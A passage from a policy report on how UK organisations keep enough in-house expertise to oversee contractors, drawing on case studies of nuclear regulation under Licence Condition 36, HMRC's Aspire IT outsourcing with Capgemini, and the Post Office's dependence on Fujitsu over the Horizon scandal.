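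Under the current guide, a licensee could in principle defend having only embedded contractors in a field. The 1999 auditors were stricter and considered at least one employee per post part of a bare minimum. Using only contractors would be a reasonable temporary measure, but a licensee that did so for long would be relying on another company to train and keep its experts.

ONR has also become more willing to let licensees share expertise. In 1999 the inspectorate held up British Energy's plan to merge the technical teams of its two licensees. In January 2025 three licensees, which run or are building most of Britain's large reactors, became equal owners of Nuclear Services, a company that works for all three. ONR assessed the change and did not object. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025) reports that when inspectors visited in March 2025, they found improvements in how the licensees specified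 work and held the company to account. But the licensees' oversight was inconsistent, and it was still undecided which core capability each had to identify. ONR rated the arrangement green because it found no significant problem, but it decided to raise a formal issue about the shortfalls.

### How ONR enforces the rule

ONR rates its inspections by colour. Green generally means that it plans no formal action, while amber means that it wants an improvement and will track it through a "regulatory issue". For Licence Condition 36, ONR tells inspectors to speak to people at every level, from the board to the workforce, and to sample recent reorganisations. It also tells them to watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as persistent staff shortages, late maintenance and posts long held by people who are not fully qualified.

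Sellafield, the largest of the old nuclear sites, received an amber rating for this condition in 2026. The company is removing radioactive waste from two ageing sets of silos and merging the teams that run them. ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026) reports some benefits from the merger, but the inspectors found that planning for people and skills was not mature enough to support the work. Planning at one of the silos appeared reactive, and it was unclear how the merged unit would operate in future. The inspectors doubted that the company knew which staff it would need later. They did not question the competence of its current staff, and the company passed their checks on training, qualifications and operating instructions.

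Dounreay was also reorganising. Inspectors visited in May 2024, six weeks after a new structure took effect, and decided it was too early to give a rating. ONR's *Dounreay* records that leaders understood the purpose of the change but supervisors and operators were less sure. An inspection in June 2026 resulted in a green rating with minor shortfalls. In ONR's *Dounreay* report on that visit, the inspector warned that the amount of change, together with planned retirements, might affect the site's ability to stay safe and secure, and asked for further assurances.

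Inspectors often raise problems with contractors under conditions other than Licence Condition 36, such as those on management systems and staff qualifications. For example, ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports amber ratings from two inspections at the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. The first covered factory acceptance tests, in which a buyer checks equipment before it leaves the supplier. Most of the testing was satisfactory, but ONR found a significant shortfall in governance and oversight and raised an issue about the licensee's intelligent-customer capability. The second, in February 2026, found that the licensee's quality department had enough qualified staff but weak control over how the department was changing.

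The most detailed example concerns Groupe ADF, which makes tanks and pressure vessels for Hinkley Point C. ONR inspected the site and the manufacturer early in 2025. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025) reports poor control of welding materials, shortcomings in the X-ray-type images used to check repaired welds, and no specified surveillance checks for welding inspection. ONR also questioned whether the licensee was overseeing the manufacturer adequately. An intelligent customer is supposed to catch failures like these.

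The licensee had closed seven of the nine resulting actions by December 2025 and had credible plans for the other two, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026). The inspector changed the rating to green. One sample of evidence about staff qualifications still fell short, but a review by the licensee's own welding expert found no technical concern.

Some licensees do well. In July 2026 inspectors examined how the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, was managing the contractors refurbishing a ventilation system. They compared its arrangements with NS-TAST-GD-049, spoke to engineering, quality and supply-chain staff, and walked round the project. ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) records a green rating.

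In these cases ONR gave advice, made follow-up visits and raised regulatory issues. None of the reports describes an order to halt a reorganisation, though ONR's power to give such an order presumably makes its advice more persuasive.

### The complaint that regulation costs too much

In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, set up by the government, called for wide-ranging changes to nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, reports that the Taskforce considered the sector too cautious about risk and wanted simpler safety cases that licensees could use in practice. The summary cautions that a safety case would still need enough technical detail to satisfy ONR.

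A critic could make the same complaint about the intelligent-customer rule, because the licensee pays a contractor to do work and then pays its own engineers to understand and check it. If every licensee does this, they will also compete for the same scarce specialists. Shared bodies such as Nuclear Services may reduce the cost, but they again raise the auditors' question of whether each licensee can still make its own judgements.

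The Taskforce's recommendation on safety cases might help intelligent customers. If a licensee's staff can use a safety case, they can also question it, whereas a very long and complicated one may leave them dependent on the consultants who wrote it. Cutting the number of people who can read safety cases would make it harder for licensees to be intelligent customers.

ONR's reply has been conciliatory. Its chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, wrote in the 2026 licensing guide that the Taskforce had identified areas where ONR could be ambitious and more efficient. In its corporate plan, ONR (2026) insisted that safety and security remained paramount but accepted that it must "embrace working differently". It has also endorsed nine principles, agreed between government, regulators and industry, under which the effort spent proving a plant safe should be proportionate to the risk. Nuclear Engineering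 International reports that ONR set up a policy team to clear up misunderstandings about its guidance. Before the Taskforce reported, ONR had already withdrawn 98 regulatory specifications from former Magnox sites that were being decommissioned. ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) presents this as saving both sides time and money.

So far ONR has kept the intelligent-customer requirement. Its licensing guide of April 2026 repeats the definitions of core safety capability and intelligent customer. A new applicant doesn't need all its expertise when it applies, but it needs credible plans to acquire it. Its arrangements for Licence Condition 36 must be among the first it completes. ONR may also ask the applicant to spend time working as if it already held a licence, so inspectors can see whether its arrangements function.

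### Does the requirement work?

The evidence that ONR's rules make buyers supervise their contractors well is fairly thin. ONR's guide lists several failures to which decisions about contractors contributed directly, including the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, and problems in building reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland. These cases support the idea that buyers need to supervise contractors well, but they don't establish that the rules bring this about.

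A government review, *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* (2022), found that ONR was respected for its technical ability, and proposed no change to its form or functions. But a good regulator and a safe industry could have many causes besides this requirement. Every British licensee is subject to it, so there are no similar British operators without it to compare them with.

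The inspection reports are more useful. In the Groupe ADF case, ONR found weak oversight of a supplier, and the licensee then corrected most of what was wrong. The case also shows that a licensee can have an intelligent-customer policy, a staffing baseline and a regulator monitoring it, and still need that regulator to inspect the welding at the factory.

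## Britain's tax authority and its outsourced IT, from 1994 to today

In 1994 the Inland Revenue, which collected Britain's income and company taxes, handed its computing to an American company, Electronic Data Systems (EDS). About 2,000 of the department's IT staff moved to EDS with the work. For the next ten years EDS ran the tax systems and built new ones.

The department had auditors but no counterpart to the nuclear inspectors, who could order a licensee to stop cutting its experts. Most of the evidence in this case comes from the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, and from the Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs question officials about the auditors' findings.

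According to the National Audit Office's *ASPIRE* (2006), the Inland Revenue valued its contract with EDS at £1 billion in 1994, leaving out inflation and any growth in the work. By 2000 it expected to pay £2 billion, and the final bill was £2.5 billion. The auditors attributed most of the increase to the department's growing demand for IT.

The Inland Revenue acquired a second large supplier in 1999, when it merged with the agency that collected national insurance, the payroll contributions that entitle people to a state pension. The agency kept its records on a system called NIRS2, which the consultancy Accenture had built and was running under a ten-year contract.

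### Finding a rival for EDS

In 1998, the Inland Revenue began to plan for the end of its EDS contract, which was six years away. Its lawyers advised that EDS's competitors could challenge an extension, and European rules required an open competition. But at first hardly any other companies wanted to take part, because they saw little chance of beating a supplier that had run the systems for years.

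Senior officials tried to persuade the industry that the contest would be fair. But a newcomer could still spend millions on a bid and lose, perhaps after the department had used it only to bargain with EDS. So the department offered to pay the losing finalist up to £3.4 million towards its "due diligence", the checks a company makes before committing to a price.

The newcomers also worried that the department knew what EDS could do but had no way to assess their own abilities. The department therefore helped pay for studies, costing about £10.8 million in total, in which the bidders could demonstrate their skills. It never used the results directly, but its staff got to know the bidders and got some practice in new ways of working.

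The biggest obstacle for a new supplier was the cost of taking over. It would have to win over EDS's staff, move equipment and learn about 250 systems, whereas EDS would have to do very little. The Inland Revenue agreed to pay these costs and to leave them out when comparing bids. This was an important factor in the French IT company Capgemini's decision to bid.

The department also needed EDS's help with any handover, and a company that has just lost a contract has little reason to give it. In 2002, more than a year before choosing a winner, the Inland Revenue negotiated exit clauses that bound EDS to provide support and information to a successor. EDS presumably had good reason to agree, since it wanted the next contract too.

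The department shortlisted three groups and negotiated until the end with two of them, Capgemini with Fujitsu and EDS with Accenture. It then chose Capgemini. The new contract, known as Aspire, began in July 2004 and was to last ten years.

Capgemini became the prime contractor, with Fujitsu and others working under it. The Inland Revenue had considered dividing the work among several suppliers but estimated that this would cost at least £4.19 billion over ten years, compared with £3.85 billion for a single lead supplier and £4.13 billion for extending the old contracts.

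### What it cost to switch

Capgemini's final bid of £2,830 million was £32 million higher than the rival bid, but the department considered Capgemini's technical offer much better.

The move to Capgemini cost the department £47.5 million. Capgemini received £37.6 million of this for taking over, and EDS and Accenture together received £5.7 million for helping. The rest went mainly on consultants and the government's own staff. The competition had cost another £27.5 million, which brings the total to £75 million, or about 2.7% of the winning bid.

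Changing supplier accounted for about £43 million of this, or 1.5% of the winning bid. The rest would have been spent even if EDS had won, because the competition would have cost much the same and EDS estimated that it would have needed £4.4 million for its own transition to the new contract.

The decision to leave transition costs out of the comparison did favour Capgemini, as this calculation shows:

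| £ million | Capgemini and Fujitsu | EDS and Accenture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final bid | 2,830.0 | 2,798.0 |
| Supplier's transition costs | 37.6 | 4.4 |
| Total | 2,867.6 | 2,802.4 |

With these costs included, the gap between the bids doubles from £32 million to about £65 million. Taxpayers paid the transition costs whether or not they appeared in the comparison, so EDS could reasonably have complained. But the department might otherwise have had no second bidder. Both final bids were more than 20% below the department's estimate of what the work should cost, a difference of over £700 million. Some of that difference was optimism about future efficiency, but £75 million still seems a sensible price for real competition.

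The National Audit Office agreed that the payments were justified, but questioned whether they needed to be so high. The department signed the contract before settling which costs would qualify, so the two sides spent part of the handover arguing about them. Capgemini also earned a 15.5% profit margin on its transition costs.

The £75 million excludes another £14 million that the department paid Accenture for the right to keep using NIRS2, the system that held the nation's pension records. Accenture owned the system's intellectual property. Together, the two sums come to about 3.1% of the winning bid.

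### Where the knowledge went

The main handover took six months and caused no major disruption, even though nearly 100 projects were under way. It went smoothly largely because the same people kept doing the work. Of the 2,928 EDS staff on the contract, 2,811 (96%) moved to Capgemini, including 224 of the 280 (80%) whom the department and Capgemini had identified as key. Capgemini also took over 219 of EDS's 226 subcontractors.

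EDS helped by agreeing to make up a £65 million shortfall in the pensions of the staff who were leaving. During the handover, it could release people from the tax work only once Capgemini confirmed that it could cover their work. Some staff who did not transfer remained available for advice, though the department used them for only three months.

The Inland Revenue had shown that it could replace a very large supplier, but it had not brought knowledge of its systems back into the department. That knowledge had moved from the government to EDS in 1994, and in 2004 it moved from EDS to Capgemini along with the staff, who kept the work going.

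The department also lost much of what it had learned from the competition, because only one of the 15 officials who had worked on the procurement stayed to manage the contract. The department then took 18 months to form an overall view of the contract's performance.

In 2005 the Inland Revenue merged with the customs service to form HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). The new department employed about 1,950 people to work on IT, roughly 30 for every 70 at its suppliers. To save money, it wanted to bring this closer to 20 for every 80. Like British Energy, it wrongly expected its workload to fall.

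The 2006 auditors nevertheless accepted that HMRC had enough expertise to check its supplier's proposals. In 2014, the National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had been "overly dependent on the technical capability of the Aspire suppliers" from 2004 to 2012. Both judgements cover roughly 2004 to 2006, which suggests that this kind of dependence is hard for outsiders to see while the service is running well.

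### The national insurance system

NIRS2 was much harder to move. It held more than 70 million records and ran on ageing technology, so it needed new hardware, a new operating system and a new database. The Inland Revenue included this upgrade in the Aspire competition, so any winner other than Accenture would have to learn the system while upgrading it.

Accenture had proposed to do the upgrade in phases, but Capgemini proposed to do it all at once, over Christmas 2004. Capgemini's plan surprised the department at first. The department had limited in-house knowledge of the technology in NIRS2, which must have made it harder to tell whether the plan was realistic. The auditors later called the plan ambitious, given how little Capgemini knew about the system.

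Capgemini and Fujitsu ran into major problems, and in November 2004 they and the department agreed to postpone the upgrade. Capgemini kept Accenture on as a subcontractor and switched to a phased approach. The upgraded system was not fully operational until November 2005.

National insurance records remained available throughout, and Capgemini and Fujitsu paid £7.9 million of the £9.9 million cost of finishing the delayed work. HMRC's own costs stayed within its original budget, so it decided that establishing all the causes of the failure was not worthwhile. This saved some effort, but HMRC missed a chance to learn about a system it did not know well.

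The lack of in-house knowledge was one of several difficulties. Accenture's contract also made it harder to share information with a successor, Accenture and Capgemini cooperated less well at first, and Accenture's staff were less willing than EDS's to change employer. The staff's reluctance probably made the lack of in-house knowledge matter more. The department could manage without understanding the EDS systems well because the people who did understand them moved to Capgemini. Fewer of the NIRS2 experts moved, the department could not fill the gap, and Capgemini had to hire Accenture.

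### How £4.1 billion became £10.4 billion

HMRC spent £539 million in the first year of Aspire, against a plan of £384 million, mainly because it ordered more projects than it had expected. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) estimated that the total would reach £10.4 billion by 2017, compared with £4.1 billion when the department evaluated Capgemini's bid. Both totals are in 2013–14 prices, so they are not directly comparable with the bids above.

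The auditors attributed the whole £6.3 billion difference to extra work and a longer contract, so it should not be treated as an overrun on the original job. Bringing in the customs service's IT cost £1.0 billion, more ambitious changes and additional services cost £3.0 billion, and extending the contract by three years cost £2.3 billion.

After 2004 HMRC did not put any significant part of Aspire out to competition. It sometimes compared Capgemini's prices with the market, and found evidence that it was paying too much. It used these comparisons in negotiations, and estimated that it had saved £750 million by March 2014.

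HMRC also gave up some of its rights in return for quick savings. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) lists these concessions. In 2007 HMRC extended the contract to 2017 and gave up its right to withdraw services from it. In 2009 it granted Capgemini and its subcontractors exclusivity, promised to spend a minimum amount, suspended its option to compare prices until 2011, and let the two main suppliers keep more of their profits. Five years after replacing EDS, HMRC no longer had the right to move any service to another supplier. It recovered some of these rights from 2012.

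HMRC made these concessions because it had to meet a series of tight budgets. An official who has to balance this year's accounts benefits from an immediate saving, while the right to hold a competition may only benefit a successor. The Public Accounts Committee later said that suppliers had outmanoeuvred HMRC at key moments.

The suppliers earned £1.2 billion in profit on the £7.9 billion that HMRC paid up to March 2014, a margin of about 16%, compared with a target of 12.3% when the contract began. The difference is worth about £290 million on that spending. HMRC thought 16% was comparable with the rest of the industry, but the auditors said such a large contract was difficult to compare with others. Profit grew largely because the amount of work grew.

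The profit figures suggest that weak control cost hundreds of millions of pounds rather than billions, but they exclude waste that earned nobody a profit. Mark Dearnley, HMRC's chief digital and information officer, gave an example in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). HMRC had been using about 7% of its servers' capacity and paying £30,000 a year for a typical server. It was now running shared servers itself for about £6,000 each. Newer technology explains part of that fall, but a customer with more engineers of its own might have asked about the unused capacity sooner.

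HMRC also made its suppliers harder to judge. In more than 80% of projects, it and Capgemini changed the agreed scope, timetable or budget, and it is hard to show that a supplier has failed to meet a specification that keeps changing. The changes usually reduced risk, and some change is normal, but the auditors thought there were too many and that they made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account.

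### A stable service

IT outsourcing often works, and Aspire kept the tax system running. It supported the collection of around £500 billion a year with few serious failures. From April 2008, 95% of major projects went live without a high-priority incident. The average employee lost about 46 hours of work to unavailable IT in 2007–08, but about six and a half in 2013–14. HMRC's operating costs fell by 30% between 2006–07 and 2013–14, and the auditors considered the work through Aspire central to HMRC's improvements.

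Some projects did go badly. One of the worst problems came when HMRC centralised its databases for the tax that employers deduct from wages. HMRC blamed its own processes, not its suppliers.

The National Audit Office concluded in 2014 that Aspire had been an appropriate way to handle complicated, long-term problems, but that HMRC had not managed it rigorously enough. It also thought that a long partnership can become too accommodating. By 2016 it was calling the systems "stable but expensive" and said the contract had contributed to HMRC's technology becoming out of date. A tax office can take years to notice that its systems are falling behind if they keep running.

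### Ninety-five people and four thousand

The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) illustrates how uneven the relationship had become. HMRC had 95 people working on Aspire, while its suppliers had about 4,000, including 2,500 at Capgemini and most of the rest at Fujitsu.

HMRC still had people who could run critical systems, though not those Capgemini ran. It had about 1,500 IT staff, and some 300 civil servants still ran systems that brought in 34% of all tax. The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, was unimpressed to hear that these civil servants wrote code. Dearnley replied that it was "proper coding" and that the ports and ferries would stop if those systems failed.

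The tax authority had also handed over responsibility for the overall design, meaning how all the systems fitted together, and began to take it back after 2012. Dearnley told the committee that design determined the cost of IT, so a department that leaves design to its supplier also lets the supplier decide much of what the department will pay.

The auditors believed that technical dependence had limited HMRC's ability to manage the contract commercially. Even excellent negotiators could have struggled, because a threat to move a service elsewhere is not very convincing when nobody on the buyer's side knows what moving it would involve.

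In 2016 Richard Bacon, a member of the committee, asked Dearnley whether HMRC had outsourced its knowledge of its IT along with the IT itself. Dearnley said this was inevitable in any large "black-box" deal, because "there are details that you don't know are going on". HMRC was still learning about its own systems while it was breaking up the contract.

### Leaving Aspire

By then the government had turned against contracts like Aspire. In 2014 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, limited most IT contracts to £100 million and ruled out extensions without a compelling case. HMRC's first plan, in November 2014, was to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and bring up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff in-house. The MPs on the Public Accounts Committee said HMRC appeared "overly complacent" about the size of the task (*Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report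 published*, 2015).

Capgemini agreed in outline to the complete exit in December 2014. In February 2015, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would extend its own contract with another IT company. Capgemini argued that the government had changed its policy and that the December agreement was no longer balanced. It wanted extensions for some services before it would release others early.

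HMRC did not know that the other department was about to do this. Dearnley later told the Public Accounts Committee that it made no difference, because a full exit by 2017 would have been too risky. He may be right, since ministers also asked for other options and HMRC had promised savings that depended on stable IT. But the National Audit Office wrote that HMRC changed its approach when Capgemini's negotiating position grew stronger. A department's ability to replace a supplier can therefore depend on what other departments do, especially if the supplier keeps better track of the departments' decisions than they do of one another's.

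HMRC settled on a slower exit. In January 2015 it took over the contracts with Fujitsu and Accenture, worth about £250 million a year, which Capgemini had managed until then. In December it brought three services in-house, along with 228 of the suppliers' staff and contractors. It was due to offer a transfer to another 380 people by June 2016, and to some smaller groups later. Ministers had approved a plan that kept several services with Capgemini and Fujitsu until 2020.

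The 228 joined a new company that HMRC owned, Revenue & Customs Digital Technology Services, instead of becoming civil servants. The company could offer higher basic pay and a smaller pension. HMRC needed these people because they knew its old systems and would be hard to replace, but it did not want to set a precedent for pay across government. About 27% of those who could have transferred chose not to, compared with 4% when EDS's staff moved to Capgemini. The two figures may not be quite comparable, and Dearnley had expected to lose more, but they suggest that experts move more readily between companies than from a company to the state.

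HMRC set aside up to £700 million for the exit, about as much as it was spending on Aspire in a year. Replacing EDS had cost about a fifth of the planned first-year spending on the new contract. This is only a rough comparison, because the £700 million covered different things, including buying equipment and a large allowance for things going wrong.

In return, HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21, three-quarters of it by removing or reducing suppliers' profits and overheads. The slower exit was worth 30% to 60% less to HMRC than the plan to bring more services in-house, mostly because HMRC would keep paying those profits and overheads. HMRC accepted the smaller benefit to reduce the risk to tax collection.

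By April 2016 HMRC had also assessed 1,061 of its own IT staff, about two-thirds of the total. It found a skills gap of 25%, meaning that the average employee was not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their job required. Dearnley said that the industry average was 29%, so the figure doesn't show that HMRC's staff were unusually weak. But the skills most in need of improvement included software development methods and service design, which HMRC had been paying Capgemini to provide for more than ten years.

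### Who runs the systems now

In June 2016 Dearnley thought it very unlikely that Capgemini's work under Aspire would continue beyond 2020. Capgemini (2019) announced another extension in September 2019. Computer Weekly's *HMRC extends contract with Capgemini but embeds flexibility* reported that HMRC had changed how it worked with the company as part of a programme to open its IT to more suppliers, including small ones.

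The prime contract for supporting these applications was due to expire in June 2022. In its notice about the replacement, HMRC planned a three-year contract with two optional extra years, and expected to need less support as it retired old systems. Capgemini holds the 2022 contract for systems from the Aspire era. In July 2025 HMRC extended it by £107 million without a competition, bringing the total to £322 million, according to The Register's *Capgemini wins £107M HMRC extension* and The Executive Brief's *HMRC gives Capgemini £600M contact center win, delays £2.4B CRM call*. The extension may simply have used the optional years.

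Capgemini has also won new contracts for software development teams (HMRC, 2025) and for managing data (HMRC, 2025). In 2026 it won a competition to lead the replacement of HMRC's telephone helplines, as *HM Revenue & Customs Awards Capgemini Contact Centre Contract* reports. The largest recent contract went to the American software firm Salesforce. It is worth up to £2 billion and includes AI tools for the staff who handle tax cases, according to Ingham (2026) in *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*.

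| Supplier | Work | Maximum or total value | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capgemini | Support for Aspire-era applications | £322 million | From 2022, extended in 2025 |
| Capgemini | Software development teams | £100 million | January 2025 to January 2031 |
| Capgemini | Data management | £172.4 million | December 2025 to December 2029 |
| Capgemini and two subcontractors | Contact centres | £600 million | From May 2026 |
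| Salesforce | Software for tax services, with AI tools | £2 billion | 15 years from 2026 |

Capgemini's four contracts add up to almost £1.2 billion over several years, far less than HMRC used to spend through Aspire. HMRC can now put each contract out to tender or end it separately, which it could not do in 2009. But Capgemini still supports many of the old systems, more than 20 years after it took over from EDS.

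The Salesforce contract is harder to reconcile with what HMRC said it had learned. In 2015 HMRC aimed to keep new IT contracts to three years and below £100 million, though it allowed for exceptions. The Salesforce contract could last 15 years, two more than Aspire, and be worth 20 times that limit.

HMRC also remains locked in to Fujitsu for the system that administers income tax for everyone who files their own return. The system runs on Fujitsu's proprietary version of VME, a mainframe operating system from the 1970s. In 2025 HMRC gave Fujitsu another three-year contract to host it, and described this as "the only option" until it could move the system elsewhere. It has set up a programme to make the move before the contract expires, with a possible six-month extension.

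HMRC has continued to replace some contractors with its own staff. Koopman (2026) reports in *HMRC claws back £1m cutting ties with outside tech suppliers* that HMRC saved £1 million a year on contractors by replacing a decades-old outsourcing arrangement. This saving is small compared with the contracts above.

Dearnley put HMRC's in-house IT workforce at 1,600 or 1,700 people in 2016. That figure is little guide to how many of them could run a system if its supplier left. One reason for optimism is that, under the contract for software teams, Capgemini's developers are meant to work in teams with civil servants. If the civil servants write and test some of the software themselves, they will get the hands-on practice that the nuclear inspectors thought a buyer needed, but if they mostly attend meetings, only Capgemini's developers will know how the system works, as happened before.

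## The Post Office and Fujitsu's Horizon system: relying on the supplier to judge its own work

Horizon is the computer system used at the counters of the Post Office, a state-owned company with more than 11,500 branches. It records every sale, cash withdrawal and bill payment, and calculates how much money and stock a branch should have. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run branches, count the actual money and stock. When the count fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference, so a software error could be mistaken for theft.

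Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting because of faulty Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of these prosecutions. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024, and victims had received about £1.6 billion by June 2026, according to BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*.

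In 1996 a subsidiary of the British computer company ICL won the contract for Horizon, which was originally meant to handle welfare payments too. According to Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*, the Japanese company Fujitsu acquired ICL in 1998, the benefits agency withdrew in 1999, and the project became a branch accounting system.

### What the Post Office could see

Fujitsu wrote the software, ran the data centres and employed the engineers who fixed faults. Those engineers kept a log of known errors, with notes on how to deal with each one. When subpostmasters later sued the Post Office and asked for the log, the Post Office replied that the log belonged to Fujitsu and that the Post Office did not control it.

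A Post Office manager who wanted to know whether Horizon had caused a shortfall therefore had to ask Fujitsu. When Pamela Stubbs's branch began to show unexplained shortfalls after more than two decades of good service, Post Office staff tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu, according to a March 2019 judgment published in evidence by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The Post Office called none of these staff as witnesses, so the judge could not establish how much they knew.

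The Post Office kept telling people who complained about Horizon that the system was "robust", as Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) describes. The Post Office had no independent way of knowing whether this was true.

### Could Fujitsu change a branch's accounts?

The Post Office's cases against subpostmasters depended on the idea that only people in a branch could affect that branch's accounts. If an engineer at Fujitsu's offices could also affect them, a shortfall might have nothing to do with the subpostmaster.

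Fujitsu's engineers could change branch records remotely from the beginning, and sometimes did so to repair faulty data. In the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, each branch kept its records on its own computers. Engineers could insert a transaction remotely, in some cases so that it appeared to come from the branch. The next version, Horizon Online, kept the records centrally, and some Fujitsu staff had the privileges to change them.

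By 2010, at least some people at the Post Office had reason to know that Fujitsu could change branch accounts. That autumn, staff from both companies met to discuss a bug that had given some branches the wrong balance. One option was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into the branches' accounts. According to the meeting notes, this might lead to questions about tampering, and changing a branch's data without telling the branch could have moral implications. The staff preferred another solution, but anyone who read the notes would have known that the first was possible.

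In 2011 the Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, recommended tighter control over Fujitsu staff with privileged access. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, reported a former subpostmaster's claim that he had watched someone at Fujitsu's offices alter a branch's figures. The Post Office denied that this could have happened. According to Stotles, a review that the Post Office commissioned from the accountancy firm Deloitte in 2014 found that remote alteration was possible.

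In January 2015 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, was preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee. She emailed colleagues to ask for the true answer on whether Horizon could be accessed remotely, and added, "I need to say no it is not possible". She later told the public inquiry that a Fujitsu executive had once compared Horizon's security to Fort Knox.

That August, after a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, spoke to the BBC, the Post Office said publicly that nobody could edit transactions once a branch had recorded them. This wording was convenient, because adding a transaction changes the balance without editing any existing one. A technically competent buyer would have asked Fujitsu questions that are much harder to answer with vague reassurance: who could add, change or delete data, how, and where those actions were recorded.

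The matter came to court because 555 subpostmasters sued. At the trial in 2019, a Fujitsu manager's first witness statement disputed Roll's account, but he accepted important parts of it in a later statement. By then the Post Office had conceded the main point. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on 16 December in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019).

A Post Office board paper summarises the result. Fujitsu had broad powers to edit branch data remotely, and the controls on them were "inadequate". The Post Office's own staff could insert transactions only when they were in the branch. Both versions of Horizon carried a "material risk" that bugs could cause shortfalls, and the first version was not robust.

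So for years the Post Office had been denying that Fujitsu could do something that Post Office staff could not do and would have struggled to detect.

### The supplier as witness

In most criminal cases in England, the police investigate and a separate prosecution service decides whether to go to court. The Post Office did both jobs itself and relied on Fujitsu for the technical evidence. Fujitsu's staff extracted the transaction records and gave statements about whether the system had been working properly.

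The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu included court, litigation and prosecution support. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a notice published that March, announced the removal of these duties. The removal had been agreed in November 2024, almost five years after the High Court's ruling.

Fujitsu's engineers knew the system best, but they were also being asked whether their employer's product was at fault. Defendants had no comparable expert and usually could not see the error log or the code. The Post Office could have tested the engineers' evidence before relying on it, but it would have needed someone who knew what to ask.

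Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010, around the time of the meeting about the faulty balances. A senior Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that this engineer had known about bugs and not disclosed them in his evidence. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness but did not tell the people already convicted. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness, which include telling the court about anything that might undermine his opinion. An experienced prosecutor would know those duties, even though an engineer might not. The Post Office was therefore bad at overseeing the legal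 evidence it got from its supplier, as well as the software.

Fujitsu has accepted some responsibility. Its European chief executive, Paul Patterson, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in January 2024 that the system had bugs and the company had helped with the prosecutions. Fujitsu (2025) repeated its apology for its role in the subpostmasters' suffering and said it was talking to the government about contributing to compensation.

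The criminal responsibility of individuals is still undecided. Police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, and Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* said trials were unlikely before 2027 or 2028. At the end of November 2026, police said they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to BBC coverage listed on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

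### Would experts have helped?

Many people would say that the Post Office needed more honest managers rather than better engineers, and that expertise is useless if management will not listen.

The inquiry's published findings mostly support them. In the first volume of the inquiry's report, its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of employees at both companies knew Horizon Online could show gains and losses that did not exist. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes his finding that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the earlier version could make errors, yet the company "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate.

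That volume, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. A year later Williams was still completing the other five, which he intends to publish together. He has therefore not yet published his full account of who understood the technology, and when.

The Post Office managers' handling of the remote-access question also looks bad. By the summer of 2014 they had an expert answer from Deloitte. In 2016 the Post Office's new chairman commissioned a further review by a barrister, which led to more work by Deloitte, but the Post Office stopped that work once the subpostmasters had begun to sue. Fraser compared the company's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. An in-house engineer would not obviously have had more influence than an outside firm it had paid for a report.

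However, ignorance and dishonesty can reinforce each other. A manager who asks only the supplier can repeat a false answer without knowing it is false, and has little reason to look for a better one. This would have been much harder if the Post Office had employed people to read Fujitsu's error log every week, because managers would have had a poor excuse for repeating Fujitsu's answer when their own staff had written down the opposite.

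In-house experts would probably have made the most difference in the early 2000s, when the prosecutions were beginning and the Post Office had taken fewer public positions that would be embarrassing to abandon. They could have checked whether a disputed shortfall matched a known bug, and questioned a Fujitsu engineer's statement before it went to court. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert in the High Court, had never worked on Horizon, but he found evidence of many bugs once he had access to Fujitsu's records. Someone in-house could have started the same work more than a decade earlier.

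They could not have made the board disclose what they found, and some might have kept quiet because their employer wanted to recover money from subpostmasters and protect its reputation. The Post Office staff at the 2010 meeting understood enough to worry about tampering, yet five years later the company denied that it could happen.

A nuclear operator's engineers have some protection against this, because an inspector can interview them in confidence and order the operator to act. Nobody outside the Post Office had a similar power over Horizon. The government owned the Post Office, but ministers generally relied on it to judge the system, and it relied on Fujitsu. Any solution would have needed both experts and somebody independent who could hear from them.

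### Trying to leave Fujitsu

The Post Office announced in 2021 that it intended to leave Horizon. Five years later Fujitsu is still running it.

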